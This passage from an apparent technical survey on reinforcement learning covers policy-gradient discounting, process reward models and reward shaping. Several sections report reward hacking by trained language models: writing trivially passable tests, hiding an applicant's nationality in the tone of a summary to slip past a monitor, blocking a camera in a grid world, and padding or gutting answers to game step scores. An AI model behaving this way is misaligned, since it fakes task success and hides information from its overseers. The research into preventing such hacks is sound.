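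In this example the update still raises both probabilities, as it should. But Nota and Thomas found a task in which the same update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has a single parameter, so it must choose action A with the same probability p in every state. In the first state, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. In the second, A gives −2 but leads to a later reward of 100, while B gives 2 but leads to a later reward of −100. Always choosing A is best, whether the agent counts only the first reward or all of them.

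With γ = 0, the correct gradient uses only the first state and pushes towards A with a strength of 2p(1−p). The usual update adds the second state at full weight, which pushes towards B twice as strongly, so the total is −2p(1−p). The agent learns to choose B and gets a total return of −99 instead of 99. Nota and Thomas write that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. Neural networks also share parameters between states, so using a single parameter for both states is less artificial than it looks.

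These examples don't mean that the usual update generally fails. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats it as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient and shows that the error is at most proportional to 1−γ. Nota and Thomas's proof also covers only the plain update summed over each episode, so it doesn't rule out that PPO follows the gradient of a temporary objective for each fixed batch of data. They reviewed eight popular algorithms and found that all of them omit the factor, though only one of the papers pointed this out. It is still an open question why these methods work so well in practice.

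Potential-based shaping neither causes nor cures this problem, because the potential acts as a baseline with or without the factor γᵗ.

### A short-sighted gradient at any discount factor

A learner that follows the exact policy gradient can still be short-sighted in a way that a higher γ does not fix. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives an example with two states, left and right, and two actions with the same names. The reward is −1 for each step spent staying in the left state, −2 for moving between the states, and 0 for staying in the right state. The agent chooses right with the same probability θ in both states, perhaps because it cannot tell them apart. It starts in the left state 60% of the time, and γ = 0.8.

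An agent in the left state that always chooses left pays 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 in total. Always choosing right would cost only 2. But the policy gradient evaluates a single different action, followed by the current policy. Moving right once and then choosing left forever costs

2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.8² × 5 = 6.8

which is worse than 5. The agent pays to reach the free state and then immediately pays to leave it. For the agent as a whole, the expected cost is

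5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ²

It rises from 5.4 for always left before falling to 1.2 for always right, so an agent that starts with θ below 0.325 learns to choose left every time.

The agent has to choose right repeatedly to benefit from the free state, but it draws each action separately, so it rarely does this when θ is small. At θ = 0.01, it chooses right twice in a row with a probability of only 0.0001. The gradient at θ = 0 leaves out such double choices. Raising γ doesn't help, because a single move right from the left state lowers the discounted return by 1 + γ, which is 1.8 at γ = 0.8 and 1.99 at γ = 0.99.

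DeWeese and Qu propose a k-step policy gradient. During training, the agent draws a complete rule, such as "always right", and follows it for k steps before drawing again, so the gradient measures the rule's effect over all k steps. The table shows what this changes when the agent currently always chooses left.

| k | Cost of k moves right from the left state, then always left | Slope of the expected cost at θ = 0 |
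|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 | +7.8 |
| 2 | 5.84 | +1.1 |
| 3 | 5.07 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 4.46 | −2.1 |

At k = 3, trying right from the left state still incurs a penalty of slightly more than 5, but the reduction in penalties in episodes that start in the right state outweighs this. The slope becomes negative, so the agent can leave the poor policy.

DeWeese and Qu prove that the gap to the best deterministic policy shrinks in proportion to γᵏ. Their bound is conservative, and in this example it guarantees a gap below 1 only when k is at least 20. Computing the gradient also takes more computation as k grows. So far they have tested the method only on small examples with known transitions and costs.

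The problem arises here because the agent cannot choose differently in the two states. If it could, it would first learn to stay in the right-hand state, and moving there would then become worthwhile. Potential-based shaping would not remove the trap, but a plain bonus could. With a bonus of 1.75 for each move from left to right, the expected cost would be 5.4 − 0.25θ − 5θ², which falls steadily as θ rises to 1. The agent would not gain by moving back and forth to collect the bonus, because a round trip would still cost 2.25.

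### Short-sighted training on purpose

A short horizon can also prevent an agent from learning harmful plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which trains an agent only on the reward for its current step, equivalent to γ = 0. To give the agent foresight, an overseer adds an approval reward for actions that seem likely to help later. The overseer must judge each action without seeing its actual consequences.

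MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action earns little by itself but sets up a high reward later. In ordinary training, the later reward reinforces the early action, even if the overseer doesn't understand the connection. MONA removes this reinforcement, so the agent has no incentive to set up such a plan.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on how thorough they were. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in how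 far back they credited later ones.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hide the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

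The third environment was a grid world in which an agent had to push one block into a hole for a reward of 1, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it recorded a block going in. The agent could push one block in front of the camera, then put both blocks in the hole and collect the reward twice. The researchers varied the horizon and added random errors to the approval. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to obstruct the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

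Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA's approval as a kind of reward shaping. In the grid world, the approval came from the value function of a policy that did the task properly. That value function would also be a natural choice of potential. But if the agent had been trained with that potential in the standard shaping formula to maximise its return over the whole episode, the potential would have cancelled out and blocking the camera would still have been the best policy. MONA works because its short horizon prevents this cancellation, so the agent's foresight comes from the overseer.

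The approval must not depend on the actual outcome. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and calculated the approval from the result. The agent again learned to secretly signal the applicant's nationality to this copy through the tone of its summary.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that returns the expected answer to each test without solving the problem. It could also learn to mislead the overseer about whether an action is useful. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge reliably.

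MONA also prevents the agent from learning good plans that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead. They intended it for future systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

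## Step-by-step rewards in training language models

MONA relies on an overseer that judges each action in advance. In most work on language models, a process reward model has a similar role. This second model reads a problem and a partial answer, then scores the latest step. In mathematics, a sound step might score close to 1 and a clear mistake below 0.

Training such a model requires answers with a label for every step. The best-known collection, PRM800K, has 800,000 human labels but covers only 12,000 problems, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues point out in *ScalePRM* (2025). A cheaper method is to have a language model finish the answer many times from a given step and use the share of correct results as that step's label. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones.

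Process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The chosen answer was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single answer.

Using the scores as rewards in training proved harder. In 2025, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in developing the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Researchers have since found several reasons why such training fails, and some have got better results on long tasks with step-by-step rewards than with outcome rewards.

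### From step scores to the gradient

The policy gradient needs a weight for every step, which then applies to all the tokens in that step. If the process reward model gives step t the score rₜ and the answer has n steps, the usual weight is the undiscounted return:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

The alternative is to credit each score only to the step that received it, so the weight is rₜ minus a baseline. This is the same as setting γ = 0 for the process reward.

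Summing a step's reward with the rewards that follow lowers the weight of a good step that comes before a mistake. This is right if the step led to the mistake and wrong if it didn't. Crediting each step with only its own reward avoids lowering the weight, but gives the step no credit for setting up later success.

Summing the step rewards also lets a model raise its return by writing more steps that score well, much as the robot in the corridor could by pacing.

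### A nine-step answer

Cheng and colleagues use a real answer from training to show the effect of summing. The first three steps are "thinking", in which the model prepares to solve the problem, and in the other six it attempts a solution and makes mistakes. The table, which leaves out baselines, gives each step's score and its weight under summation and under their alternative, the min-form rule, at two settings of a temperature T.

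| Step | Part | Score | Summed | Min-form, T = 1 | Min-form, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
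| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With summation, the update makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including step 4, which scored 0.90. If the model had stopped after step 3, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54. Over many updates, the model learns to produce thinking steps without any solving steps.

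### The min-form rule

People who use a process reward model to choose among answers often rate each answer by its worst step, because one mistake can spoil a solution. Cheng and colleagues apply the same standard in training, in a method they call PURE. The model maximises the expected value of its lowest step score. If w is the worst step, the return is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

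Every step up to the worst one receives the worst score, because those steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing, because they can't change that score.

In practice, PURE replaces each score with

rₜ* = rₜ · exp(−rₜ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the new scores in the usual way. The lower a score is, the more weight it gets. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and all the others drop to zero, which gives the formula above. The researchers trained with T = 0.1.

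In the nine-step answer, the min-form rule makes every step less likely, as an outcome reward would for a wrong answer. The return also stays within the range of a single score, so adding steps does not raise it.

But a minimum can only stay the same or fall as an answer gets longer. The nine-step answer has a minimum of −0.70, whereas stopping after the third step would have given 0.75. The min-form rule therefore stops rewarding the model for accumulating steps, without rewarding it for finishing the solution.

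### Results with and without outcome rewards

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 maths problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not they added outcome rewards. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by step 80. The table shows the averages with the min-form rule. In the last column, the model also received an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems.

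| Model | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Process reward only | Process reward and 10% outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The process reward alone did about as well as the outcome reward, and it reached the same accuracy on one benchmark with about 30% as many training steps. Adding outcome rewards for 800 problems improved all three models further.

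The best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on one benchmark. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the combined method scored 82.5%, while either reward alone scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for the outcome reward alone. The other two models had more even gains, as each beat its outcome-only counterpart on four benchmarks and tied on the fifth. All the scores come from the best checkpoint saved during training.

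### Answers with too few steps or too many

Thinking without solving was one of three kinds of reward hacking that Cheng and colleagues observed. In the second, the model wrote its whole answer as one very long step. This happened because the baseline subtracted the average step score once for every remaining step, so of two answers with the same total score, the one with more steps had more subtracted. The version of GRPO that normalises step rewards has the same flaw. The researchers fixed it by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum answer length, so that the baseline no longer depended on the number of steps.

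In the third kind, the model stopped answering and wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so it gave such a line a high score without taking into account that no solution followed. This happened in every experiment that used only process rewards, even with the min-form rule. In one run it began at step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Using outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented it.

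Rahman and colleagues ran into the opposite problem as well. Their process reward model explains its judgement of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole answer. In one experiment, the reward for an answer with k correct steps out of n was

0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where y is 1 if the verdict is "correct" and 0 otherwise. The number of steps and the reward rose together throughout training. A problem that the model solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later, with simple additions split into several calculations.

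Splitting a solution into more steps raises the reward because each mistake becomes a smaller share of the total. With one wrong step, a 19-step solution is 94.7% correct and a 39-step solution is 97.4% correct. The reward rises by only about 0.01, but if all the answers in a group get the same verdict, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn that difference into a large advantage.

A second formula gave each step of an n-step answer a score of 1/n if it was correct and −1/n if it was wrong, so a fully correct answer always totalled 1. This time, the model put its entire solution into one step. The method normalised the step scores before adding them, which again favoured answers with fewer steps.

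In Rahman and colleagues' main result, the process reward model checked every step of an answer, but the reward used only its final verdict, not the step scores. Every token in an answer received the same advantage. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers against the correct ones. A reward model trained to give a verdict without checking the steps did much worse. Checking the steps therefore helped, even though the policy gradient did not credit them separately.

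Step scores could still improve accuracy. On three benchmarks, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 44.0% when the researchers reinforced only the correct steps in successful answers and discouraged only the wrong steps in failed ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, this method also led to answers padded with extra steps.

A reward model that gives a single verdict can also be hacked. Before the researchers added strict format rules, the model learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model gave the appended solution full reward, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell to nearly zero. Outcome rewards based on known answers can fail too. In one of the PURE experiments with doubled process rewards, a few long, repetitive answers happened to end in the correct result, and training collapsed within five updates.

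### Editing film trailers

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested process rewards on much longer tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can process images, to edit film trailers with software tools. The four types of task were selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them (Rough Cut), and adding sound and transitions (Fine Cut). They used 716 tasks for training and 81 from other films for testing.

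The outcome reward was a score between 0 and 1 for the finished work. For the process reward, another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn three times as +1, 0 or −1. A turn is one response from the agent, which may include several tool calls. The researchers averaged the three scores and normalised them against other attempts at the same task and the same turn number. The advantage for turn t was

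Aₜ = A(outcome) + λ · Aₜ(process)

so each turn received credit only for its own process score. One run kept the weight λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then lowered it according to

λ = 0.5 · (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

where u is the number of the update. The weight was 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and zero from update 30 onward.

| Task | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Fixed weight | Decayed weight |
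|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent trained this way looked at more images and corrected itself more often than the one trained on outcomes alone, but it made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52. It ran out of turns or tokens in 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% for the outcome-only agent. It often kept gathering evidence and never delivered a result.

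The scoring rules may have contributed to this. A turn earned +1 if it produced new, relevant information or a substantial edit, while routine file operations earned 0. Another inspection could therefore score higher than saving the finished work. Crediting each turn only for its own score prevents the accumulation that ruined the summed version of PURE, but it doesn't make the agent consider how many turns it uses.

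The agent trained with the decaying weight had the best overall score and exceeded its limits in only 6.2% of attempts. Nearly 90% of its overall advantage over the outcome-only agent came from Fine Cut, the longest task, which took the untrained model 87 turns on average. On that task, even the agent trained with a fixed weight did better than the outcome-only agent.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut benefited because good and bad turns are more mixed in that task. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad, while at most 12% were bad in the other tasks. An outcome reward reinforces or discourages all the turns in an attempt together, so it is least informative when the turns differ most in quality.

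The researchers trained each version only once, and they had already seen the fixed-weight run decline when they chose when to lower the weight. Chance is unlikely to explain the large difference in unfinished attempts, but it could explain the differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the outcome-only and decayed versions on two of the shorter tasks.

### The process reward already in GRPO

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) argues that an explicit process reward may add little on shorter tasks because GRPO already derives one from the outcomes. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but several answers in a group often begin with the same tokens. The update adds up those answers' advantages on the shared tokens, so its net effect there depends on how well the answers did on average.

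Suppose three of the six answers in a group share the same opening and have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three have rewards of 0.5 each. The group's mean reward is 0.42, and the advantages of the three answers with the shared opening are +1.55, −1.11 and −1.11. These average −0.22, so the update makes the shared opening less probable, while the rest of the successful answer becomes more probable. The update would be the same if a process reward model had scored the opening at 0.33, the average reward of the answers that begin with it.

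Sullivan and Koller proved that the two updates are identical if GRPO weights all tokens equally and makes one update per batch. In a training run on maths problems with six answers per group, they found that at least two answers shared an opening in 99.8% of 6,700 groups. A single shared token counts, so this figure alone is a poor measure of how much step-level information GRPO receives. But the shared portion grew considerably during training as the model's answers became more alike.

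They consider it a flaw that a shared opening counts once for every answer that contains it. In the example, the update lowers the probability of the best answer's opening with three times the weight. They tested the effect in a small task with four left-or-right choices. One of the 16 paths had a reward of 1, the seven others with the same first move had −1, and the remaining eight had 0.7. The model trained with GRPO found the best path early in training but then stopped choosing it in all five runs. When they divided each token's update by the number of answers sharing it, the model chose the best path 75% of the time at the end of training.

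However, GRPO's update follows the policy gradient theorem here. For a model that chooses at random, the correct first move leads to an average reward of −0.75, compared with 0.7 for the other move. The gradient therefore points away from the best path, towards a local optimum. The correction deliberately departs from that gradient. On real problems, the corrected version also scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons across two models and five maths benchmarks.

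The implicit process reward has the same limits as the outcomes it comes from. If every attempt in a group fails, the reward is zero at every step. After two attempts diverge, it can't distinguish a good step from a bad one within either of them. Long tasks make both problems worse, because success is rarer and tool results soon make the attempts diverge.

Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO) extends the idea by comparing actions taken in the same state in different attempts, even if the attempts reached that state by different routes. It works well where states recur. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained with GiGPO had a success rate of 88.8% on household tasks in a text-based simulation, compared with 69.0% with GRPO. On web research tasks, where two attempts seldom reach exactly the same state, GiGPO did slightly worse than GRPO in *TRACE* (Tao,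 Peng and colleagues, 2026).

### Evidence from long tasks

The best evidence for step-by-step rewards comes from tasks with many turns. *HISR* (2026) reports that on three such benchmarks, PPO and GRPO with outcome rewards did only slightly better than supervised training, and sometimes did worse. It also reports that methods with dense process rewards partly overcame this problem.

Tao and colleagues trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents, with up to 60 tool calls per question. Their process reward doesn't rate the quality of a search. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model calculates how probable the known correct answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. If dₖ is the average negative log-probability per token of that answer after k calls, plus a small constant, the next call earns

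log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

A call that halves the remaining gap receives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, regardless of the gap's size. A call that returns nothing useful receives about zero, and one that misleads the model receives a negative reward. Because these rewards are differences in a potential, their sum depends only on the start and end of the search, and extra calls can't inflate it.

A search may only list links, while the next call opens the decisive document. To give the search some credit, the researchers averaged the rewards over three calls, with less weight on later ones. They then multiplied the result by 0.2 and added it to the usual outcome advantage. Because of the averaging, the sum no longer cancels exactly.

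| Model | Untrained | Outcome reward only | With process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 7.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 8.4% | 36.4% | 42.6% |

These results are for BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed set of documents. The process reward also improved both models on three benchmarks that required searching the live web, by 1.6 to 8 percentage points. Each result comes from a single training run, but the process reward improved the score in all eight comparisons.

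The settings affected accuracy as much as the method did. With the smaller model, accuracy fell to 31.1% when the researchers gave the process reward the highest weight they tried. When they spread each reward over the largest number of calls, accuracy was 28.9%, slightly lower than with the outcome reward alone.

Liu and colleagues used process rewards only to find better training examples. A separate model predicted how much each step contributed to the final result. When an agent in a simulated online shop trained on these predictions alone, its success rate rose and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. The researchers therefore trained a temporary copy of the agent on the predictions for three updates, let it attempt the tasks, and replaced the predicted rewards for its attempts with the real outcomes. The main agent learned from the most successful of these attempts and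 from its own, and never trained on the predictions.

This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate in the shop from 65.1% to 70.6% with GRPO and from 57.3% to 69.3% with PPO, averaged over three runs. The extra training of the temporary copy doesn't explain the gain, because the GRPO agent reached only 64.1% when that copy trained on outcomes instead. The process reward had led to successful attempts that outcome training rarely produced. Gains were mostly smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which the researchers attribute to its ability to find varied solutions by itself.

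### When process rewards work

Models can hack process rewards even when they also receive an outcome reward. The summed version of PURE collapsed although a tenth of the problems had outcome rewards, and the video-editing agent had an outcome reward on every task. In both cases, the model could keep earning process rewards by doing more of something that usually accompanies good work, such as thinking or inspecting images. The web research agent could not do this to the same extent, because its reward measured whether a tool call had made the correct answer more probable. It kept the same process-reward weight throughout training and still outperformed the outcome-only agent.

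That kind of reward requires a known answer. The video-editing tasks had reference answers from the released trailers, but in Fine Cut other choices can be just as good. In all four task types, the process reward came from a judge's opinion of each turn. Such opinions seem most useful early in training, when the agent still has a lot to learn from them, and least reliable after it has adapted to them. Lowering the process reward's weight to zero, or using process rewards only to find examples, lets the outcome reward determine the final policy.

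The potential gain from process rewards also depends on how much the model can learn from outcomes alone. Process rewards helped most in Fine Cut and web research, where an attempt has dozens of turns and one score at the end gives little information about any single turn. On shorter editing tasks, GRPO with outcome rewards did about as well. The maths results are an exception, since PURE improved on outcome rewards even though the answers were fairly short. However, its best version used both kinds of reward. These comparisons involve different models, tasks and scoring methods, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

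## Methods for gaining from intermediate rewards without losing the goal

Intermediate rewards are most useful early in training, when the agent rarely completes its task, and most dangerous later, when it has learned to collect them. The methods in this section limit that danger by canceling the intermediate rewards later in the episode, adjusting their weight, or giving them only when the task succeeds.

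### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping assumes a fixed potential, but a designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward uses each potential as it stood when the agent arrived in the state:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The agent adds a state's value of Φ to its reward when it enters the state and subtracts the same value when it leaves, so the two terms cancel even if Φ has changed in the meantime.

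This breaks if the potentials change over time and the program mistakenly looks up both after the move. Suppose there is no discounting and every potential rises by 0.01 per step. The program then subtracts 0.01 too much at each step, which lowers the episode's return by 0.01 for every step taken and so penalizes long episodes. If the potentials were falling, the mistake would reward long episodes instead. The program can avoid both effects by storing each state's potential on arrival and subtracting that stored value after the next move.

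### Turning advice into a potential

It is often easier to write a rule such as "reward moves to the right" than to assign a number to every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such rule into a potential, called dynamic potential-based advice. The agent learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), from the negative of the advice reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

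Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice, so the shaping reward equals the advice while having the form of a potential difference. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy stays the same if Φ starts at zero.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. The shaped value of an action is its true value minus the current potential, Φₜ(s, a), not the initial one. The current potential is no longer zero and differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best.

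They demonstrated the error in a grid of two by two cells with γ = 0.3. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and the advice gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. A rough calculation shows why such advice is harmful. If the agent simply receives both rewards, entering the goal from a neighbouring cell is worth 1, while stepping away and back forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10. The agent with dynamic advice did not learn the best policy, even with more exploration. The 2015 experiments did not reveal the error because they used only good advice.

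Adding the current potential Φ back when the agent chooses an action restores the guarantee but removes the benefit. With good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without any advice. Positive advice keeps pushing Φ further below zero, so the correction is larger than the earlier bonus. Suppose the recommended action's potential was −0.4 when the agent learned its shaped value, making that value 0.4 too high. If the potential has since fallen to −1.0, adding it back makes the action look 0.6 worse than it is.

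### Advice that fades out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its action values Q from the task reward alone and learns Φ from the advice separately. It then prefers the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ accumulates the negative of the advice, so subtracting Φ favours the recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after C episodes.

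PIES found the best policy in the small grid despite the harmful advice. In a 20-by-20 grid and in cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, PIES with good advice learned faster than an agent without advice. But Behboudian and colleagues chose C separately for each kind of advice, which a designer can't do beforehand without knowing whether the advice is good. In the small grid, the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice.

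Forbes and colleagues add that PIES protects the best policy only by removing the advice for part of training. It also works on action values, which many policy-gradient agents do not learn. The closest equivalent for those agents is to lower the weight of the shaping reward over time, as in the training of the video-editing agent.

### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Bonuses for exploration are hard to write as potentials because they depend on what the agent has already seen. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2024, converts them automatically. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on as usual until the last of its N steps, when it receives

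−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₂/γ)

where Fₙ₋₂ is the bonus at the second-to-last step. The divisions by powers of γ make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 received 100 steps before the end costs 0.27 at the end.

From any step onward, the remaining bonuses and the final deduction sum to the negative of the bonuses already received, which the agent can no longer change, so the best policy stays the same. The proof requires that no bonus depends on later actions. Random network distillation (RND) meets this condition, but bonuses for "empowerment", which measure how much the agent's future actions can influence its surroundings, generally don't.

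With complete returns, the bonuses therefore act only as a baseline. PBIM can speed up learning only if the algorithm shortens returns or uses a critic that has not yet learned to predict the deduction. Forbes and colleagues put the deduction at the end so that the agent takes longer to link it to the bonuses. The bonuses stop helping if the agent learns this link before it has learned the task.

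A large deduction at the end of an episode also discourages the agent from ending it, even by succeeding. A normalised version therefore subtracts the running average bonus from each bonus, which brings the average deduction close to zero. A more general method, generalized reward matching, deducts each bonus after a fixed number of steps or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first.

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods with PPO on a key-and-door task in an 8 by 8 grid. The agent received a bonus of α/n on its nth visit to a position within an episode, with separate counts for visits with and without the key. Each episode was limited to 640 steps. The table shows how many million training steps each method needed and how long its episodes were afterwards.

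| Method | Training steps, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Episode length | Training steps, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Not learned | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Not learned | 634.7 |
| Deducted at the end, normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
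| Deducted after 10 steps | 1.01 million | 37.4 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Deducted after 1 step | 5.39 million | 36.2 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

With the larger bonus, the plain version taught the agent to take 62 steps for a task it could complete in about 36. Deducting each bonus after 10 steps removed nearly all of this delay and sped up learning. Deducting the bonuses at the end has the same theoretical guarantee, but without normalisation, the agent trained this way never learned the task.

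Forbes and colleagues also used an RND bonus in a small cliff-walking task. Q-learning without a bonus found the shortest route in about 500 episodes, while the agent with the plain bonus took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards and settled on a longer route. Of the eight agents, only the one without a bonus and the two whose bonuses were deducted after one step consistently took the shortest route at the end. The other converted bonuses preserve the best policy in theory, but some agents had not learned it after 5,000 episodes.

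### Learning the weight of a shaping reward

The methods so far use the shaping reward as the designer wrote it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let a second learning process decide how much of it to use. In their method, BiPaRS, the agent trains on

r + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

where r is the task reward, f is the shaping reward and z is an adjustable weight for each state and action. The policy learns to maximise this sum. At the same time, the method adjusts z to maximise the task return of the resulting policy.

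The one-step task with a misleading bonus shows how this works. Action A earns 1, action B earns 0.8, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for B. When the agent chooses each action half the time, the average update towards A is

0.25 × (0.2 − 0.3z)

At z = 1 this is −0.025, so the agent learns to prefer B. But raising z lowers the probability of A and therefore the task return, so the method lowers z. Once z is below 2/3, the agent learns to prefer A. If z reaches −1, the bonus becomes a penalty for B. The update is then +0.125, 2.5 times as large as without shaping, so a learned weight can make a harmful shaping reward useful.

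The difficult part is calculating how a change in z will affect the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations:

- Explicit mapping gives the weights to the policy as an additional input, so the effect of changing them can be calculated directly.
- Meta-gradient learning calculates how the weights affected the latest policy update.
- Incremental meta-gradient learning also tracks their effect through earlier updates.

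Experiments in cart-pole with PPO tested three methods that learn how to weight a shaping reward, with results averaged over 20 runs. The task reward was −1 if the pole fell, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. In one test the shaping reward was harmful, and the agent lost 0.1 whenever it pushed the cart in the direction that would straighten the pole. Agents that received this reward directly, or through dynamic potential-based advice, performed poorly throughout. In the version with continuous actions, explicit mapping reached about 130 steps and the two meta-gradient methods reached about 180, close to PPO without shaping. All three methods learned negative weights for the harmful reward. New agents that started with those weights learned faster and performed better than PPO alone.

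Flexible weights are also harder to learn. When the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a single weight for all states worked better than any of the three methods. Separate weights worked better when half of the shaping rewards were helpful and half were harmful.

Cart-pole is also an easy test because an untrained agent drops the pole in nearly every episode, so the task reward provides information from the start. If the agent never succeeded and failures earned zero, the task return would not change with z, and the method could not distinguish good shaping rewards from bad ones.

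### Learning the whole reward function

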